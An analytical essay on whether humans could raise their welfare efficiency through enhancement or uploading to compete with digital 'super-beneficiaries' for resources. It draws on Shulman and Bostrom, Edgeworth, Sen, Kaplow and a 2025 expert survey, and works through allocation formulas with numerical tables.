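# Human self-enhancement to match the resource claims of digital super-beneficiaries

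## Super-beneficiaries and the idea that humans could become them

A digital mind is a mind that runs on computer hardware instead of a living brain. Nobody has shown that a computer can have experiences, or that things can go well or badly for one, but philosophers have begun to ask what would follow if they could. Some digital minds might get far more well-being than a human does from the same amount of energy, money or hardware. A society that sent its resources wherever they did the most good would then send most of them to the digital minds. Humans might respond by using drugs, implants, genetic engineering or a move into software to raise the well-being they get from what they receive, until the digital minds no longer had the stronger claim. Writers on digital minds have hardly discussed this response, so most of the arguments for and against it come from related debates in ethics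 and economics.

### The utility monster and its successor

Robert Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, described such a being as an objection to utilitarianism, the view that the right thing to do is whatever produces the greatest total well-being, or "utility". He imagined "utility monsters" who gain far more from any sacrifice than the people who make it lose. Each time a person gives a monster a loaf of bread, total utility goes up. A utilitarian should therefore keep handing over loaves until the people have nothing, which Nozick found unacceptable.

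Derek Parfit replied to Nozick in 1984 that it is hard to imagine a life millions of times as much worth living as the best human lives. He added that a large enough population leads to a similar result and is easier to imagine. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom start from this exchange in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020). They argue that digital minds could outnumber humans and also surpass them in other ways, including cheaper upkeep, faster thought and more intense pleasure. Because there are so many routes, they think it likely that at least one would lead to what Nozick imagined.

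Shulman and Bostrom drop the word "monster", which they find pejorative, and use "super-beneficiary" to mean "a being that is superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources". *Suicidal Compassion*, an AI Frontiers essay against utilitarian thinking at AI companies, describes the new name as an attempt to make the idea more palatable. It also treats their paper as a sign that some philosophers are comfortable with surrendering the future to AIs. The second criticism fits the paper poorly, since Shulman and Bostrom look for arrangements under which humans keep a good life.

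Super-beneficiaries are defined by their efficiency, meaning the welfare, or well-being, they gain per unit of resources. Efficiency differs from capacity, which is the range of welfare a being can reach regardless of the resources required. A mind that becomes perfectly content on very little electricity, and can get no happier, has high efficiency but modest capacity. A mind that can experience bliss beyond anything human, but only by using the entire output of a power station, may have great capacity but poor efficiency.

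Shulman and Bostrom do not always distinguish how efficiently digital minds turn resources into welfare from how many such minds there are. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, points out that their list of routes opens with fast reproduction, which would make digital minds numerous without making any of them efficient. A trillion minds as efficient as humans would produce most of the world's welfare, but none would be a super-beneficiary. The objection is right, and it matters for anyone who hopes to compete through self-enhancement, because a person can change her own efficiency but not the number of other claimants.

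Shulman and Bostrom distinguish super-beneficiaries from super-patients, which are beings with superhuman moral status. Moral status is the degree to which a being's interests count for its own sake. The philosopher Shelly Kagan argued in 2019 that status comes in degrees and acts as a weight on interests, so an equally painful headache would matter more in a being of higher status. Others hold that humans already have a full moral status that nothing can exceed. Shulman and Bostrom mostly leave super-patients aside, because the case for super-beneficiaries needs only the milder assumption that a digital mind could have the same status as a human. A person who caught up with a super-beneficiary by raising her welfare efficiency would not catch up with a super-patient unless the change also gave her more of whatever confers moral status.

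### Three accounts of welfare

How easily a mind could become a super-beneficiary depends on what welfare is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* defines it as what is ultimately good for a person, not merely useful for getting something else. Philosophers usually follow Parfit in sorting theories of welfare into three kinds, a division that *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* disputes. Hedonist theories hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. Desire theories hold that it goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. Objective list theories hold that certain things, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, make a life better whether or not the person enjoys or wants them.

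Shulman and Bostrom argue that super-beneficiaries are possible under all three theories of welfare. An engineer could build a mind whose pleasures never fade through boredom, or one whose only wish is for someone to press a certain red button once. A mind with a superhuman memory could keep up more and deeper friendships than any person can. Switching from one theory to another doesn't avoid the problem, but it does affect which beings pose it and what a human would have to change to match them.

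All of this assumes that welfare can be compared between minds. The Forum poster doubts this for pleasure. On what they consider one of the best accounts of such comparisons, every mind that can feel pleasure has the same maximum intensity, so no being could feel more intense pleasure than a human can. A commenter replied with a case that also fits self-enhancement, in which a human brain is copied into software and then altered in small steps, each of which heightens its experiences. Each version can be compared with the one before it, so the chain connects the ordinary human to the altered mind. But the commenter doubted that the chain would establish *how much* more intense the later experiences were, and a rule that adds up welfare needs that number.

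### Why the problem reaches beyond utilitarianism

Shulman and Bostrom argue that utility monsters are a problem for non-utilitarians too. Many moral views forbid taking people's property to benefit others, and treat giving away one's own as generous rather than obligatory. But Shulman and Bostrom say that a good deal lies outside private property, including state aid and natural resources, and that most people accept some principle of equal treatment in sharing it out.

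Their example is a universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, which people often propose as a remedy for unemployment caused by AI. If digital minds have at least as strong a claim to the payment as humans and multiply quickly, an equal payment to everyone falls below what a human needs to live. If the state instead aims at the same benefit for everyone, and so spends where each unit of money sustains the most life, the payments go to the minds that are cheapest to run.

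Shulman and Bostrom consider a case in which the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could keep ten digital minds going for a year, a ratio of 120 to 1. An invented example with the same ratio shows how an equal share of income could fall below what a human needs to live. A state distributes 1,000 units of income equally among 100 human citizens, who each need 6 units to live and receive 10. Then 9,900 digital minds join them, each of which needs 0.05 units. An equal share is now 0.1 units, which is twice what a digital mind needs and a sixtieth of what a human needs.

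The Forum post objects that equal treatment does not require equal payments. Many states give disabled people extra benefits, and few people call this unfair, so a state could likewise pay humans more because they need more. This is a good reply to the equal stipend, but it does not make the budget larger. In the example, paying everyone exactly what they need costs 600 units for the humans and 495 for the digital minds, which exceeds the budget by 95. The state can close the gap by letting either 16 humans or 1,900 digital minds die. Anyone, utilitarian or not, who thinks 1,900 deaths are worse than 16 when all the victims have the same moral status will side with the digital minds.

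Shulman and Bostrom see two ways to avoid this outcome, which a state could combine: openly favouring humans, or restricting how fast digital minds reproduce. The restriction seems to violate reproductive liberty, but they think it may be defensible because human societies would probably pass similar laws if people could have a baby every few minutes by putting garden waste into a machine. Voting raises the same difficulty, because under one person, one vote, a large majority of digital minds would control both the transfer payments and the property system that might otherwise protect humans.

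### The compromise of 99.99% and 0.01%

Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies without trying to settle who has the better claim: all resources to humans, all resources to super-beneficiaries, or 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. For a utilitarian who adds up welfare, the split is about 99.99% as good as giving the super-beneficiaries everything. From an ordinary human point of view, they suggest, it may be at least 90% as good as giving humans everything, because an economy run by digital minds would be many orders of magnitude richer than the present one. Each side gives up little, so each has reason to prefer the split to a gamble on getting all or nothing.

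The Forum post describes the 90% figure as unexplained and suggests that it may rest on diminishing returns, meaning that once people are very rich, more wealth adds little to their lives. The result then depends heavily on how quickly returns diminish. Suppose human welfare grows with the logarithm of resources, so every tenfold increase adds the same amount. Cutting the human share from all resources to a ten-thousandth removes four of these steps. If having all the resources would put humans *n* steps above zero welfare, the split leaves them with a fraction 1 − 4/*n* of that welfare. Keeping 90% requires *n* to be 40, which means total resources 10⁴⁰ times the zero-welfare level. With 20 steps, they keep 80%. If human welfare instead levels off at a ceiling that a moderately rich person already comes close to, 90% is easy to reach. Shulman and Bostrom offer the figure tentatively and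 don't commit to a particular curve.

Self-enhancement would change how a person's welfare rises with resources. The Forum post cites Bostrom's earlier paper *Astronomical Waste*, which allowed that people in a technologically mature future might have found expensive new ways to reach very high well-being. For a person whose welfare rose in direct proportion to her resources, 0.01% of everything would be exactly 0.01% as good as everything. She might live far better on that share than an unenhanced person could, but she would lose the reason she was given for accepting it. A human who learns to turn enormous wealth into welfare therefore has a stronger claim under a rule that allocates resources according to the welfare they produce, and a stronger complaint against a compromise that assumes human needs are modest. This follows from combining Shulman and Bostrom's points with those in the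 Forum post, though neither source draws the conclusion.

### Self-enhancement as an answer

Shulman and Bostrom touch only briefly on the idea that humans could become super-beneficiaries themselves. They describe the lives that digital minds might lead, free of pain and disease and rich in happiness and understanding, and say in a footnote that some of these goods could be "at least partially available to enhanced or uploaded human beings". An upload is a person's mind continued or copied as a program that emulates the brain. The footnote concerns what humans might enjoy, and they do not return to it when they discuss who should receive what.

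A super-beneficiary has a strong claim to resources because of how much it gains from them, whatever its body is made of. A human who came to enjoy the same goods and gain as much would therefore have an equally strong claim. Uploading would also ease the shortfall in the basic-income example. If the 100 humans could live as software on 0.05 units each, their needs would fall from 600 units to 5, and the budget of 1,000 would cover everybody with half left over, at least until the population grew again.

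Bostrom and Shulman (2023) return to the subject in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, but do not make this argument. They repeat the compromise and add that advanced AI could give humans perfect health, extreme longevity, "superhappiness", cognitive enhancement and, after uploading, much faster thought. They present these as benefits that humans might receive in a good future. They also list minimum shares for humanity, warning that the case for each is weaker than for the one before: a fantastically good life for everybody, with the option of "posthuman" development; a quadrillionth of the accessible universe's resources for each person; and control by existing humanity of a significant fraction of all resources, for example 10%. That last share is a thousand times the 0.01% in the compromise. Bostrom and Shulman defend it as humanity's share of the gains, and their defence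 does not depend on how much welfare humans could derive from it.

In his older work on human enhancement, Bostrom asks a different question, whether becoming posthuman would be good for the person who does it. Vaccari (2019), in *Why Should We Become Posthuman*, argues that Bostrom has not shown even this, because the idea of posthumanity is too unintelligible to give anyone a reason to pursue it. If Vaccari is right, the same objection applies to becoming a super-beneficiary, since a person can hardly aim at a level of welfare that she cannot understand.

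Nobody seems to have developed self-enhancement into an answer to the conflict over resources. This finding is tentative because it rests on a few searches of the web and of preprints, and does not cover Bostrom's later book *Deep Utopia*. In its simplest form, the proposal is that humans should raise their welfare efficiency, their capacity or both, so that a rule that allocates resources by welfare gives them a share they can live well on. For this to work, the changes must be possible without unacceptable sacrifice, and the person must survive them. Digital minds must also not improve further in the meantime, and those who apply the rule must be willing to count a capacity that somebody acquired in order to claim more resources.

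### What experts expect

How urgent this is depends on whether digital minds arrive, and in what form. Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people on such questions in February and March 2025 for *Futures with Digital Minds*. Respondents included 18 digital minds researchers, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics; the other 4 claimed no specific expertise. Caviola and Saad defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and asked respondents to consider only those with at least roughly human-level capacity for welfare.

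The median respondent gave a 73% chance that someone will eventually create a digital mind, a 40% chance that it will happen by 2040, and a 65% chance that it will happen by 2100. Caviola and Saad then asked respondents to assume that the first digital mind is a machine-learning system created in or before 2040, and to estimate how soon afterwards the combined welfare capacity of all digital minds would match that of a given number of humans.

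| Combined welfare capacity equal to | Median estimate, years after the first digital mind |
|---|---|
| 1,000 humans | 1 |
| 1 million humans | 2 |
| 1 billion humans | 5 |
| 1 trillion humans | 10 |

A trillion is more than a hundred times the present human population. Respondents disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. Even without those who answered "never", the mean for a trillion was almost 500 years. One participant also noted that the assumption biases the answers, because if someone manages to build a digital mind by 2040, digital minds are probably easy to make and many more will follow soon.

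Respondents expected far less welfare to come from individual minds of enormous capacity. Their median estimate was that, ten years after the first digital mind, 7.5% of all digital welfare would come from minds with over 1,000 times the welfare capacity of a typical human. The mean was 23.1% and the most common answer was 0%. Doubters thought ten years was too short for the necessary technical breakthroughs, saw little commercial reason to build such minds, or suspected that welfare grows more slowly than computing power. Some questioned whether "1,000 times" is a meaningful measure of welfare capacity. Others argued that a digital mind's welfare has no obvious limit, and that faster hardware could fit many more ordinary experiences into each hour. One argument was that such minds will contribute either almost nothing or almost everything, so a middling estimate would reflect uncertainty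 between the two rather than a likely outcome.

Caviola and Saad call these minds super-beneficiaries, but they define them by capacity, whereas Shulman and Bostrom define them by efficiency. A digital mind with human-level capacity that used a hundredth of the resources a human needs would be a super-beneficiary for Shulman and Bostrom but would not count toward the 7.5%. There could therefore be a severe conflict over resources even if the low expectations on this question are right. The growth estimates do not measure efficiency either, because they leave out how much energy and hardware the trillion humans' worth of capacity would use. Respondents mentioned human enhancement only in passing, when they discussed who would produce digital minds and suggested that humans might merge with advanced AI to boost their cognition and well-being.

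Caviola and Saad advise caution with their survey's numbers. They recruited largely through research groups and professional networks that already take digital minds seriously, which probably raised the estimates, and they place more weight on the reasons respondents gave. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, explains why welfare is especially hard to forecast. Forecasters have to guess how future systems will think and where one mind ends and the next begins, and rival theories of welfare can yield different totals for the same future. Shiller instead counts systems with observable traits such as stable goals, personality and general intelligence, and estimates possibly hundreds of millions by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, with an uncertainty of several orders of magnitude. Because this count avoids the dispute over welfare, it does not measure how strong a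 claim those systems would have on resources. The survey is better evidence of what informed people consider possible, and of where they disagree, than of when competition for resources would begin.

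## How an allocation rule turns welfare efficiency into a share of resources

The idea that resources should go to those who get the most out of them is much older than the debate about digital minds. In *The Hedonical Calculus* (1879, reprinted with slight changes in his 1881 book *Mathematical Psychics*), the economist Francis Ysidro Edgeworth asked how a society should divide a fixed stock of means, chiefly wealth, to produce the greatest possible happiness. He defined one person as having a greater capacity for happiness than another if she gets more pleasure both from any given amount of means and from any given addition to it. This is close to what Shulman and Bostrom call efficiency. Edgeworth also assumed diminishing returns at every level of means.

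Edgeworth imagined handing out the means in small portions. Everyone starts with just enough to reach the zero point of happiness. The next portion goes to someone with the highest capacity for pleasure, and the one after that to another person in the same group, because the first would now gain less from another. Once a further portion would do more good for someone in the group with the next-highest capacity, that group starts receiving portions too. People of equal capacity end up with equal means, and in general "the more capable of pleasure shall have more means". The 1881 version adds that they shall also have more pleasure.

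Without the guaranteed minimum, some people might fall below the zero point. Edgeworth doubted that they would fall far below it while others rose far above, because no amount of refined pleasure could make up for extreme physical deprivation. If having nothing means infinite suffering, the best division of resources approaches equality as the total shrinks, even between people of unequal capacity.

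Edgeworth admitted that capacity for happiness was hard to measure but thought people could already judge it roughly. He thought "supposed differences of capacity" provided a utilitarian basis for the privileges of rank and talent, and of men over women. He also thought there was a better case for giving extra votes to people with more capacity for happiness than for equal suffrage. His mathematics supports none of these judgements, because it shows how to divide resources only when the capacities are already known. Capacities would be even harder to assess in digital minds.

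### Sen's objection

The economist Amartya Sen (1979), in *Equality of What?*, turned the same reasoning against utilitarianism. He imagined dividing income between a disabled person and a "pleasure-wizard" who gets twice as much utility from any given income. Maximizing total utility means giving the pleasure-wizard more income. The disabled person is then doubly worse off, because she receives less income and gets less utility from the same amount. If everyone had the same utility function, the rule would make them equally well off, but Sen considers this an accident of the assumption, not a sign that utilitarians care about equality.

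Sen limits his claim in three ways. He does not say that a person with low utility always gains less from extra income. If she gains more, a utilitarian would give her more. He also takes utility to describe how people actually fare, since otherwise anyone could defend the utilitarian rule by adjusting the numbers to match the moral importance of each person's needs. Finally, he doesn't assume that disadvantage must outweigh efficiency, since giving any weight to a person's being worse off overall already departs from utilitarianism.

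Compared with a super-beneficiary, every unenhanced human would be in the position of Sen's disabled person. Sen's objection gives humans a reason to reject competing on efficiency, whether or not they could win.

### Three formulas for the share

How much more an efficient claimant receives depends on how welfare rises with resources. Suppose each claimant has an efficiency *a* and receives a share *x* of a fixed total. With diminishing returns, total welfare is greatest when every claimant would gain the same amount of welfare from one more unit of resources. Economists call this gain marginal utility, or marginal welfare. If it differed between claimants, moving resources to those who would gain more would raise the total. The shares in the table follow from this condition by elementary calculus.

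| Welfare from a share *x* | Marginal welfare | Division that maximizes total welfare |
|---|---|---|
| *a*·*x* | *a* | everything to the claimant with the highest *a* |
| *a*·*x*^(1−η)/(1−η) | *a*/*x*^η | shares proportional to *a*^(1/η) |
| (*a*·*x*)^(1−η)/(1−η) | *a*^(1−η)/*x*^η | shares proportional to *a*^((1−η)/η) |

The parameter η (eta) measures how fast returns diminish. If a claimant's share doubles, her marginal welfare falls to half its previous value when η is 1 and to a quarter when η is 2. The fractions in the first column are undefined at η = 1, so the logarithms *a*·log *x* and log(*a*·*x*) replace them.

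With the formula *a*·*x*, returns do not diminish, so the most efficient claimant always gains the most from additional resources. A human with an efficiency of 999 gets nothing beside a digital mind with an efficiency of 1,000. Giving the digital mind everything produces 1,000 units of welfare, while an equal split produces 999.5, so the human loses her half for a 0.05% gain in total welfare. She would still get nothing after raising her efficiency from 1 to 999, but would get all the resources if she then raised it to 1,001.

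Shulman and Bostrom give a reason to take this extreme case seriously. A digital mind could use extra hardware to think faster and so fit more subjective years into each calendar year. They expect its gains to be nearly proportional to its spending at low speeds, with costs rising more steeply only near the technology's limits. They also say that once super-beneficiaries exist, a simple utilitarian should conclude that humans ought to hand over everything and perish if they are no longer useful for others' welfare.

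The formula *a*·*x*^(1−η)/(1−η) fits Sen's example, in which the disabled person gets half as much utility at every level of income. Her share is 20% if η is ½, 33% if η is 1, and 41% if η is 2. Faster diminishing returns bring the shares closer together, but the more efficient claimant always receives more.

This formula needs an adjustment for η above 1, because it gives negative numbers, so a larger *a* would mean lower welfare instead of greater efficiency. With η = 2, one can instead write welfare as *a*·(*c* − 1/*x*), where *c* is a constant. A larger *a* then means higher welfare wherever *x* is greater than 1/*c*. The constant does not affect marginal welfare, so the shares stay the same.

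In the formula (*a*·*x*)^(1−η)/(1−η), efficiency multiplies resources, so a claimant who is twice as efficient benefits as if she had received twice the resources. Each unit does more for her, which strengthens her claim, but she is also further along the curve, where additional resources add less, which weakens it. If η is below 1, the first effect is stronger and efficiency raises her share. At η = 1 the two effects cancel, and everyone receives the same share regardless of efficiency. Above 1 the second effect is stronger, and efficiency lowers her share.

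Sen's example comes out differently under this formula. Suppose the disabled person gets less from her income because half of it goes on costs that the pleasure-wizard doesn't have. With η = 2, she now receives 59% of the resources instead of 41%. She is worse off than the pleasure-wizard on the same income in both versions, but the rule now compensates her for this instead of penalizing her.

Louis Kaplow (2008), in *Optimal Policy with Heterogeneous Preferences*, describes the difference as one between enjoying a good more and being able to use it more effectively. A digital mind might surpass a human in both ways. It might get more intense pleasure from the same experience, which is a case of enjoying more. It might also be cheaper to maintain, which is closer to using resources more effectively, since a little spending on electricity would do for it what much more spending on food and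 housing does for a human.

A rule that favours the worse off can produce the same shares. *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization* (2021) describes a family of such rules called alpha fairness. They maximize the sum of *u*^(1−alpha)/(1−alpha) over all claimants, where *u* is a claimant's utility. If *u* is *a*·*x*, each term is the formula in the last row of the table, with alpha in place of η. An alpha of 0 gives the utilitarian sum, and an alpha of 1 gives "proportional fairness", which is also a well-known solution to bargaining problems. As alpha goes to infinity, only the worst-off claimant counts.

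*Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) explains alpha as a rate of exchange. A one-unit gain for the worse-off party offsets a loss to the better-off party equal to the ratio of the higher utility to the lower, raised to the power alpha. If a digital mind is 100 times as well off as a human, one unit for the human offsets a loss of 10 units to the digital mind when alpha is ½, and 10,000 units when alpha is 2. A human who loses part of her share after becoming more efficient may therefore lose it because extra resources now do less for her, or because she is no longer so badly off that her gains deserve special weight.

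### A human against a digital mind

Suppose a rule divides resources between a digital mind with an efficiency of 1,000 and a human with an efficiency of *k* by maximizing the sum of the square roots of *a*·*x*, where *a* is each recipient's efficiency and *x* is its share of resources. Apart from a constant factor, each square root equals (*a*·*x*)^(1−η)/(1−η) with η = ½. If the human's share is *x* and the digital mind's is 1 − *x*, the sum is greatest when *k*/*x* = 1,000/(1 − *x*), so the human receives *k*/(1,000 + *k*) of the resources.

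| Human efficiency *k* | Human share | Human welfare | Digital mind's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.03 | 31.6 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.31 | 31.5 |
| 100 | 9.1% | 3.0 | 30.2 |
| 1,000 | 50% | 22.4 | 22.4 |

A human with an efficiency of 999 would receive almost half, compared with nothing when returns do not diminish. Under the square-root rule, partly catching up also increases a human's share, but the share stays small at first. A human who becomes 100 times as efficient still gets less than a tenth of the resources. Her welfare rises to about 95 times its starting level. With her original 0.1% share, it would have risen only tenfold. The rule would give a human one ten-thousandth as efficient as the digital mind 0.01% of the resources, the same share that humans would receive in Shulman and Bostrom's compromise.

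With η = 2, the human begins with almost all the resources, and her share falls as she improves. Welfare is now −1/(*a*·*x*), which is always negative, so the table lists *a*·*x* instead. This quantity rises whenever welfare does and can be read as a claimant's effective resources.

| Human efficiency *k* | Human share | Human's effective resources | Digital mind's effective resources |
|---|---|---|---|
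| 1 | 97% | 0.97 | 31 |
| 10 | 91% | 9.1 | 91 |
| 100 | 76% | 76 | 240 |
| 1,000 | 50% | 500 | 500 |

When *k* rises from 1 to 100, the human loses about a fifth of all the resources but is still far better off. The digital mind gains too, because she needs less to live well and the resources she no longer needs go to it. Under the square-root rule, by contrast, every improvement in the human's efficiency took some resources from the digital mind, so the two rules would give the parties different incentives to change their efficiency. As η increases without limit, the shares approach the point where both claimants have the same effective resources. If the efficiency gap is large, the less efficient claimant then receives nearly everything.

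Both examples assume that returns diminish equally fast for humans and digital minds. If they diminish faster for humans, a higher *a* may not be enough to secure a substantial share. Suppose welfare is *a*·*x*^(1−η)/(1−η), where *x* is the number of units of resources a claimant receives. Let *a* = 1 for both claimants, but let η be 2 for the human and ½ for the digital mind. The human's allocation is then the fourth root of the digital mind's. When the digital mind has 10,000 units, the human has 10. When it has 100 million, she has 100, and her share of the total has fallen from about 0.1% to 0.0001%. In a very rich society, a human who wanted a substantial share would have to get more from her existing uses of wealth and also find new uses that kept improving her life.

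### Marginal and total welfare

Under a welfare-maximizing rule, a claim to resources depends on how much the claimant would gain from more of them. How well off she already is does not matter by itself. Edgeworth's definition of capacity partly obscures this because it requires a person to have both more pleasure in total and more to gain from an increase. He recognized that a person could have one without the other. People who enjoy the "higher pleasures" of affection and virtue might get more happiness from a bare minimum than sensual people could get from any amount of wealth, even if the sensual people gained more from each increase. Edgeworth suggested that greater total pleasure would then matter more for deciding who should be born, and greater gains from an increase would matter more for deciding who should receive resources.

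Another example is a claimant whose welfare is (*a*·*x*)^(1−η)/(1−η), with η above 1. Raising her efficiency makes her better off at every level of resources but reduces what she would gain from more. By Edgeworth's definition, she does not have a greater capacity for happiness than before, so his conclusion that the more capable should have more means does not apply to her.

The same distinction limits the claims of some super-beneficiaries. The mind that wants only the press of a red button is extraordinarily efficient when its welfare is averaged over everything it consumes, but it has nothing to gain after one press. Suppose a digital mind gains 1,000 units of welfare per unit of resources until it has 1% of the total, and nothing after that, while a human gains one unit of welfare per unit of resources without limit. Under a welfare-maximizing rule, the digital mind gets 1% and the human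 gets the other 99%. Such minds could absorb most of the world's resources only if there were a great many of them.

A human could also become much happier without gaining any further claim to resources. A drug that raised her mood by the same amount whether she was rich or poor would increase her total welfare but leave her marginal welfare unchanged. Under a prioritarian rule, which gives extra weight to gains for the worse off, her claim would weaken because she would be better off. A treatment that removed boredom might instead raise her marginal welfare, since someone who enjoys her hundredth concert as much as her first gains more from the money for a ticket than someone who has tired of music.

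### Kaplow on taxing people who get more from goods

Kaplow asks how income tax should treat people who get different amounts of utility from what they buy. In his model, people choose how much to work and what to consume, and the government sets taxes to maximize social welfare while raising a fixed amount of revenue. He first assumes that the government can observe each person's preferences and give each type its own tax schedule. Other things being equal, people whose extra consumption adds most to social welfare should then pay lower taxes.

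That addition equals the utility the person would gain from more consumption multiplied by the weight society gives to a further gain in that person's utility. A utilitarian gives everyone's gains the same weight, so only the size of the utility gain matters. If social welfare is a strictly concave function of utility, as under a prioritarian rule, the weight falls as a person becomes better off. Kaplow distinguishes four ways in which one person might be better off than another with the same disposable income, and these lead to different taxes.

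| Source of the higher utility | Utilitarian tax | Tax with extra weight for the worse off |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoys any given amount more | lower | lower or higher |
| Uses goods more effectively | lower if η < 1, the same if η = 1, higher if η > 1 | lower or higher if η < 1, higher otherwise |
| Starts with an advantage others must pay for, such as good eyesight | higher | higher |
| Has higher well-being at every level of consumption | the same | higher |

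The first two rows correspond to the two formulas with diminishing returns, although Kaplow applies them to individual goods and lets people change how much they work in response to taxes. People who gain more from consumption work more, so at the same income they probably have a lower wage than people who gain less. The lower wage favours a higher marginal tax rate. If work responds strongly to taxes, this effect can offset or reverse the lower tax that their greater marginal utility would justify.

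The entry is "lower or higher" because two prioritarian considerations conflict: somebody who enjoys everything more gains more from additional money, but is also already better off. An extension of the share formulas shows when each consideration matters more. Suppose welfare is *a*·*x*^(1−η)/(1−η) with η below 1, and society applies an alpha-fair rule with strength *p* to welfare. The shares are then proportional to *a* raised to the power (1 − *p*)/(η + *p* − η*p*). Greater efficiency raises the share if *p* is below 1, has no effect if *p* is 1, and lowers it if *p* is above 1. With η = ½, a human with *a* = 100 beside a digital mind with *a* = 1,000 receives 1% under a simple sum, 18% when *p* is ½, half when *p* is 1, and 82% when *p* is 2. These figures apply the priority to each individual's welfare; group prioritarianism, which applies it to groups, could give different ones.

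Kaplow points out that a utilitarian needs to compare only people's gains and losses, while a rule that favours the worse off also requires comparing how well off people are. The second comparison may be much harder to make between a human and a digital mind. The one exception in the share formulas is when claimants differ only in how effectively they use resources and η is 1. Everyone then receives an equal share, so nobody needs to know the claimants' efficiencies.

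In practice, a government could probably observe welfare efficiency only in part. Kaplow also considers a government that cannot observe preferences at all and must give everyone the same income tax schedule. It may still be able to help people who gain more from consumption, by subsidizing the goods they buy unusually often. But if somebody enjoys every good more by the same factor, she buys the same mixture of goods as everyone else, and subsidies cannot target her. An enhanced human whose efficiency had risen equally for all goods would be in this position, and could benefit from her greater marginal welfare only if the state had some other way to verify it.

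Many economists have left such differences out. Arthur Pigou wrote in 1928 that taxes ought strictly to allow for differences in people's capacity for enjoyment, but because this was impossible in practice, he proposed treating all taxpayers as if they were alike (quoted in Lockwood and Weinzierl 2012, *De Gustibus non est Taxandum*). James Mirrlees made the same simplification in his 1971 model, on which most later work on optimal taxation builds.

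Lockwood and Weinzierl reintroduce differences in preferences but do not treat them as grounds for redistribution. Under their principle of "preference neutrality", the government should not redistribute if everyone has the same earning ability and people differ only in how much they care about consumption relative to leisure. Differences in preferences then matter chiefly because a high income might reflect a strong desire for goods rather than high ability. Allowing for them lowers optimal redistribution if people with higher incomes tend to care more about consumption, and could raise it if they tend to care less.

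Lockwood and Weinzierl do not discuss digital minds. If a society extended their principle to welfare efficiency, neither a super-beneficiary nor an enhanced human could claim a larger share on the grounds of high efficiency. The extension is questionable because they consider their approach natural for tastes but not necessarily for needs, and a digital mind's greater ability to benefit is not clearly a taste or a need.

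### Survival costs and the number of claimants

The share formulas assume that a claimant benefits from the first unit she receives, but a human gets nothing from an amount of food too small to keep her alive. In Kaplow's terms, having to spend resources to reach the point where others start is the reverse of a natural advantage. It increases a person's claim by lowering her utility and raising her marginal utility. This seems to help humans, whose bodies take a lot of resources to maintain, but a welfare maximizer might decide that maintaining them is not worth the resources.

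Suppose there are 100 units to divide. The human needs 6 units to live and the digital mind needs 0.05, as in the basic-income example, and the square-root rule applies to whatever each receives beyond that. If both must survive, a human with an efficiency of 1 receives 6.09 units, compared with about 0.1 if survival required no resources. But if her death counts as zero welfare rather than as a great loss, the rule gives everything to the digital mind and she dies, because total welfare is then about 316, compared with about 307 when both live.

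She receives nothing until her efficiency reaches about 64, when she becomes worth keeping alive and her allocation jumps to 11.7 units. If she could live on 0.05 units, like the digital mind, an efficiency of just over 0.5 would be enough. At an efficiency of 1, she would then receive 0.15 units, three times what she needed to survive.

Comparing marginal welfare does not reveal this threshold, because it cannot show whether a claimant should receive anything at all. Sen mentions in a footnote that the condition of equal marginal utility is problematic when marginal utility increases over some range, as it does here when a person receives just enough to survive. Edgeworth avoided the problem by treating complete deprivation as infinitely painful. A painless death would not involve that pain, so anyone who wants a welfare-based rule to protect inefficient humans must find another reason to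 count their deaths as very bad.

How much the efficiency of digital minds affects their share, relative to their number, depends on the welfare formula. Under the square-root rule, ignoring the resources minds need to survive, efficiency and numbers are interchangeable, so one digital mind with an efficiency of 1,000 receives as much as a thousand with an efficiency of 1. If welfare is instead *a*·*x*^(1−η)/(1−η), the thousand minds together receive about 32 times as much as the single efficient one when η is 2, but the single mind receives a thousand times as much as all of them when η is ½.

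Whichever formula applies, a human who becomes as efficient as the digital minds still has to share resources with all of them. Under the square-root rule, a human with an efficiency of *k* alongside *N* digital minds with an efficiency of 1,000 receives *k*/(1,000*N* + *k*) of the resources, or 1/(*N* + 1) once she has fully caught up. With diminishing returns, eight billion humans sharing with a trillion digital minds of identical efficiency and needs would together receive about 0.8% of all resources, roughly eighty times the share humans get in Shulman and Bostrom's compromise.

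## Which routes to greater welfare efficiency are open to humans

Shulman and Bostrom list nine paths by which engineers could give digital minds more welfare per unit of resources than humans get. A human who wanted to match them could take some of these paths with a biological brain and others only as an upload. A few would not make her more efficient.

### Efficiency, capacity and longer life

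A person's welfare efficiency rises only when she gets more welfare per unit of resources, so some changes would improve her life with little or no gain in efficiency. A treatment that gives her ten more good years also commits her to ten more years of food and housing. The ratio of her lifetime welfare to her lifetime consumption still improves slightly, because she needs raising and educating only once. An upload that runs twice as fast on twice the hardware has twice as much experience but uses twice the resources. The table applies this test of efficiency to the nine paths.

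| Path | What it raises | Biological human | Upload | Out of reach for a human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproductive capacity | number of minds | children, slowly | copies, as fast as hardware allows | improving herself this way |
| Cost of living | efficiency | modest savings | large savings if emulation becomes cheap | doing without simulated neurons |
| Subjective speed | capacity, at about equal cost | almost none | yes | nothing in principle |
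| Hedonic skew | efficiency | partly | more easily | changes she would not survive |
| Hedonic range | capacity, perhaps efficiency | unknown | perhaps | bliss that no humanlike mind can feel |
| Inexpensive preferences | efficiency | partly | partly | wanting only a pressed button |
| Preference strength | depends on how people compare preferences | perhaps | perhaps | unclear |
| Objective goods | capacity, sometimes efficiency | partly | much further | a blameless past |
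| Mind scale | efficiency, if the best size is not human | no | some trimming | very small or very large minds |

### Changing what a brain enjoys

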